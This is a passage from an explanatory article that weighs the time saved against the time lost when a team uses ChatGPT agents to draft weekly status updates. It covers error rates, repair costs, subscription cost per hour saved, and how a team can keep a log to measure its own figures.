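| A repair takes 1 hour | Gains 20 minutes | 6.7% |
| A repair takes 3 hours | Loses 100 minutes | 2.2% |

The time it takes to fix a mistake matters most here, and it can exceed three hours once a wrong launch date has reached people outside the team. Agents are therefore better suited to updates that are tedious to write and quick to fix, such as a weekly list of finished tasks.

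Skipping the checks would save another 40 minutes a week, but it would also let mistakes through. Without checks, the team would need less time than its original 50 minutes only if fewer than about 12% of updates went wrong. The worst case is checking that has become a formality, because the team still uses the 2 minutes and the mistakes get through.

Some weeks will also be worse than the average. If each update has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, about 36% of weeks will pass without a mistake, so one smooth week after launch is weak evidence that working this way helps. Roughly 7.5% of weeks will have three or more mistakes, and the team will lose time overall in those weeks.

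The team saves a modest amount of time for the price of the subscription. Fifty minutes a week comes to about 3.6 hours a month. At $100 a month for five Business Standard seats, the team would pay about $28 for each hour saved if it used ChatGPT for nothing else. If five people each spend an hour learning the system, the team needs six weeks to recover that time.

This calculation leaves out two things that could change the answer. An agent sometimes notices what everyone else missed, as Shipper's dot did with the flight, and one such catch a week could offset the time lost to the weekly mistake. Also, the person who saves the 6 minutes may not be the person who fixes the mistakes. If Ana's dot writes the updates and Ben corrects them, Ana will report that dots save time, and she will rate the team's total savings higher than Ben will.

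A team can replace the invented numbers with its own by keeping a log for a month. For each update, it would record the minutes saved, the minutes spent checking, and the minutes spent on repairs, including repairs by people who didn't ask for the update. At 20 updates a week, the log would cover about 80, which is enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 20% one, but not from an 8% one.
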